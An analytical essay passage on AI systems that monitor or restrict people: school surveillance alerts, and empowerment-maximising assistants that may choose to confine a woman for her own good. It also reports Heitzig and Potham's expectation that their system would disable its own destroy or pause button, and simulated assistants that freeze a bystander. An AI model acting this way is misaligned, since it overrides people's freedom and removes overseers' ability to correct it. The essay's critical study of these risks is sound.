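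Lawrence, Kansas, is one of the few districts with a known false-alarm rate. In ten months Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents there, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms. Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Polk's one-in-seven figure may not apply elsewhere, because its alerts had reached the district's safety officers and so may have been more serious on average.

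The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican wrote that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left adults little room to decide it was a stupid joke. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a teachable moment.

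A school counsellor in another Florida county had more room to use her judgment. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes how Brittani Phillips received a "severe" alert one evening about an eighth grader who had been typing to an AI therapy program. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and greets her in the hall. Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family. The outcome was good, but nobody can know whether he would have come to harm without the alert.

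Some companies that monitor students may not have a person review the software's flags before the police are contacted. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, 2025) examined the websites of 14 of these companies. Twelve said they monitor around the clock and ten said they use AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Two offered a crisis service whose staff may contact the police at their own discretion.

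Human review can also fail. At a Florida middle school, a camera system mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into lockdown although analysts are supposed to confirm each alert. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs quotes the principal's message asking parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". The school treated the system's mistake as the student's misbehaviour, much as hospital staff could read a patient's protest as a symptom.

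Social platforms do something similar with adults. In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos that suggest someone may be suicidal, and its staff can ask local police to visit. By late 2018 the company reported that emergency services had reached about 3,500 people this way, but it didn't say how many had been in danger.

OpenAI has made a distinction for ChatGPT users that resembles the old legal one between police power and parens patriae. In August 2025 it said that it might report a user to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not reporting people who talked about harming themselves, to protect their privacy. The next month it said that it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Families of users who died have sued OpenAI,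 which gives it some of the same reasons an emergency doctor has to act when in doubt.

### Empowerment as a goal for machines

These programs only pass on a warning. A more capable system, such as a home robot or an assistant that controls someone's locks and money, could restrict a person directly, and its behaviour would depend on the goal its designers gave it. One possible goal is to maximise the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their available actions can influence what happens next. An assistant with this goal doesn't need to know what the person wants, because it tries to keep as many outcomes as possible within their reach.

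Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through, or it could clear a path and let them walk wherever they like. Their robot learns to clear the path. The empowerment of a person in situation s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here A is a sequence of actions the person could take, and S′ is the situation a fixed number of steps later. H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. H(S′ | s) is how unsure an observer would be about the later situation without knowing what the person did, and H(S′ | A, s) is how unsure the observer would still be after finding out. The difference, I, is the information the actions carry about the later situation. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among their actions, so the measure covers what they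 could do, whether or not they do it.

Suppose a woman has 16 options tomorrow, each of which reliably leads to a different result. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, an observer has 4 bits of uncertainty about the result before seeing her choice (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16) and none afterward, so her empowerment is 4 bits. On a locked ward with 4 such options, it would be 2 bits. If her choices had purely random effects, it would be zero, however many options she had.

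A dead person also has 0 bits of empowerment, because only one later situation is possible whatever they might have tried to do. Salge and Polani count this as an advantage in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), because a robot that maximises a person's empowerment will try to keep them alive without needing a separate rule to do so. In one of their simulations, a robot blocks a laser beam that cannot harm it so that a person can walk past.

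The measure also resembles Lady Hale's view of the gilded cage in that a locked door lowers a resident's empowerment even if they have never tried to open it.

### Adding up a lifetime

A problem arises when a system adds up empowerment over time. Suppose the woman has a 5% chance of dying each year at liberty, where she has 16 options, and a 2% chance on the locked ward, where she has 4. If a yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so she can expect to live 20 years at liberty or 50 on the ward.

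- Free: 4 bits × 20 years = 80
- Confined: 2 bits × 50 years = 100

An agent that maximises the total locks her in. Because her risk is constant, the calculation gives the same result every year, so the agent never releases her. The total doesn't depend on whether she can decide for herself or has asked to leave.

The example assumes that confinement works. Since the ward halves her bits, it has to more than double her life expectancy to increase her total, and the research on emergency holds and on protective services in Cleveland gives little reason to expect that large a gain. An agent with accurate forecasts might therefore confine few people. But an agent that learned from hospital records could credit the ward for the safety of every patient who would have been safe anyway, which is the same error that hides clinicians' false positives.

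The result also depends on how the agent weighs future years. In the table, a 1% discount means that each year counts for 1% less than the year before.

| What the agent maximises | Free | Confined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits over her lifetime | 80 | 100 | Confine |
| Total bits, discounted by 1% a year | 67.2 | 67.1 | Free, barely |
| Total bits, discounted by 5% a year | 41 | 29 | Free |
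| Expected bits 10 years from now | 2.4 | 1.6 | Free |
| Expected bits 30 years from now | 0.9 | 1.1 | Confine |
| Total number of options over her lifetime | 320 | 200 | Free |

The fourth and fifth rows multiply her bits by her chance of still being alive at that date. Confinement's score overtakes freedom's at about 22 years. The last row shows how much the logarithm matters, because it makes losing 12 of 16 options count as losing half her freedom. A designer could choose any of these rules for technical reasons without noticing that the choice decides whether the woman is confined.

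### What the researchers say about the risk

Salge and Polani call the time horizon, or how far ahead the robot looks, a "critical limitation" of their method. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would miss things that a person dislikes now and benefits from later. They compare the longer view to environmental laws, which curtail freedom in the short term to limit damage in the long term. They also hope that a long enough horizon would by itself lead a robot to obey people and look after itself, since both help people keep their options open. But a long horizon also makes confinement worthwhile in the example. Salge said when the paper came out that he didn't want robots to protect people oppressively by removing every chance of harm, and he and Polani don't claim that their method is a complete account of ethical behaviour.

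Du and colleagues write that their objective preserves a person's autonomy. Their best evidence is a simulated grid in which blocks trap a person and a robot can move the blocks. A robot that guessed the person's destination from an incorrect list sometimes pushed a block onto the true destination, and the person waited beside it for ever. With the person trapped in the centre, this robot succeeded in only 50% to 55% of trials, while the robot that maximised empowerment always succeeded, though more slowly. This is a good argument against machines that act on a confident guess about what someone wants. But the empowerment robot also learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time, so a trade-off between the person's freedom and years of life could arise if their survival were at stake, which it wasn't in the grid.

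In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should maximise the long-term power of everyone it affects, where power is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. Their score weights losses so heavily for people with little power that the system can never justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving more power to someone who already has such a choice.

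That protection does not help the woman in the example. With the settings from Heitzig and Potham's experiment, a person who is certain to be able to reach X goals scores −X^(−1.1) a year. She scores about −0.05 with 16 options and −0.22 with 4, and if death leaves a single outcome, it scores −1. Relative to death, her free years total 0.95 × 20 = 19 and her confined years 0.78 × 50 = 39. Because the curve is steep, death scores far worse than losing 12 options, and freedom would score higher only with a yearly discount of more than about 10%. Their full model also allows for human error and deliberately avoids always choosing the top-scoring action, but this simplified version suggests that a score designed to protect people with little power can favour confining them.

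Heitzig and Potham describe the same tendency. If their system could give someone the means of self-harm, it would weigh the person's extra power now against the possible loss later, and hand over the means only if it calculated that the person was rational enough and would most probably not use them. They also expect it to disable its own "destroy" button in most cases, and perhaps its pause button too if it rates itself as very empowering. They write that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. The history of guardianship suggests that they are undesirable, because a guardian who opposes a petition to restore someone's rights may sincerely believe that the person is better off under guardianship and still be wrong. Heitzig and Potham do call for independent testing of the whole approach.

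A system may also serve someone other than the person it restricts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander on a small grid. In 27% to 96% of the 400 layouts generated, depending on the assistant's abilities and goal, the assistant left the bystander with less influence than an assistant that moved at random would have.

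The highest figure came from assistants that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. They froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, probably because its movements interfered with the plan. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had the same power to freeze but did the least damage, at 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because these assistants' calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random. In other layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it never helped the user. Many people likewise remain under guardianship because nobody around them has a reason to start the procedure that would free them.

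If a care home bought an AI system, the home would probably be the user and the resident the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal. This raised the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where an ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. Someone has to decide how much the resident's freedom counts against the home's convenience, and the researchers say there is no correct answer to copy.

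All these experiments use small simulated worlds or, in one of Du and colleagues' tests, a computer game. They show which incentives a goal creates, but not how often a real system would act on them.

### Legal rules as design requirements

The law has had to restrain well-meaning people who have the power to restrict others, and its main rules translate fairly directly into requirements for software. The last column shows how each rule has failed in practice, because a designer who copied only the wording would probably repeat the failure.

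| Legal rule | Requirement for an AI system | How the rule has failed |
|---|---|---|
| A high threshold | Restrict someone only if serious harm is highly likely and close | Judges deferred to psychiatrists without evidence of danger |
| The burden is on whoever restricts | The operator must justify the restriction; the person need not prove that they are safe | Eight states require strong proof from people who want their rights back |
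| An outside reviewer | Someone the operator doesn't choose or pay can see the evidence and lift the restriction, and the system cannot prevent it | New York's court examiners read some reports years late |
| Automatic expiry | The restriction ends on a set date unless the reviewer renews it on fresh evidence | Judges at one Virginia hospital renewed 98% of commitments |
| The least restrictive means | The system tries or rules out milder steps first and records why | Catherine Lake stayed in hospital because nobody had funded an alternative |
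| Objection counts as evidence | An objection prompts a review and never lowers the person's credibility | Guardians dismissed accusations of theft as paranoia |
| Records that reveal errors | The operator logs every forecast, including those that led to no action, and checks what happened | Hospitals kept no figures on how their predictions turned out |

The threshold for confinement has to be a fixed limit that no total benefit can outweigh. The woman's chance of dying in any one month at liberty is about 0.4%, so a rule that requires serious harm to be highly likely within a month would leave her free no matter how many years the ward might add to her life. If the designers instead subtract a penalty for confinement from the total benefit, a big enough gain in life expectancy will usually outweigh the penalty. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, the Supreme Court set a fixed limit rather than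 a penalty. However, a system with a fixed limit would let some people at modest risk die, which was Treffert's complaint about strict commitment laws.

A lower threshold makes sense for very short restrictions, as it does for emergency holds. Heitzig and Potham calculate that in a simple model where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, their system would ask for confirmation twice before obeying. The delay lasts seconds, and the person then gets what they asked for. A system that could keep asking indefinitely would need a limit on how many times it asks.

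Automatic expiry of a restriction is little use if the AI system that imposed it also decides whether to renew it. Given the same risk, the system would reach the same decision, so renewal needs fresh evidence and a different decision-maker.

Good records could also show whether restriction helps, which most research on commitment has been unable to determine. The Allegheny County study relied on chance in which doctor evaluated each patient, and a school district could introduce chance deliberately. When experienced staff disagree about an alert, the software could choose at random between two responses that they all consider acceptable, such as calling the parents that evening or having the counsellor talk to the child the next morning. After a few years, the district would know which worked better. It should not randomise cases where staff agree that a child is in immediate danger.

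### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Software might predict harm better than psychiatrists do, since it can use more information and update its forecast every hour. But false alarms about rare events such as suicide remain a problem.

Machines could also make confinement less necessary. A sensor that alerts a carer when a resident with dementia goes out at night may replace a locked door, and a machine could walk with her when no carer is free. But cheap monitoring also spreads to people nobody would have locked up. O'Daffer points out that students whose only computer comes from the school are monitored more heavily than other students.

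A program is easier to audit than a judge because an auditor can run the same case through it twice, changing only the student's race or removing the objection, and compare the results. The auditor needs access, though, and companies closely guard the false-alarm rates of school software. The district with the clarinet incident pays $250,000 for its camera system but, according to Jacobs, declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

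Uniformity is a more serious problem. Emergency doctors in Allegheny County differ widely in how readily they hold people, which is unfair to patients but limits the damage any one doctor's bad judgment can do. If every hospital used the same model, a mistake about people who speak little English, for example, would affect those patients at every hospital. The mistake might also be harder to discover than it is now, because there would be no lenient doctors left for comparison.

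Software makes it easier to produce alerts but not to check them. If each of Gaggle's 1,500 districts had as many false alarms as Lawrence, school staff would have to handle about 1.2 million in ten months. The true number is probably lower, because Lawrence is larger than the average district. But reviewers easily fall behind, as English councils' confinement reviews showed, and a reviewer with too many alerts can either leave them unread or approve whatever the software recommends.
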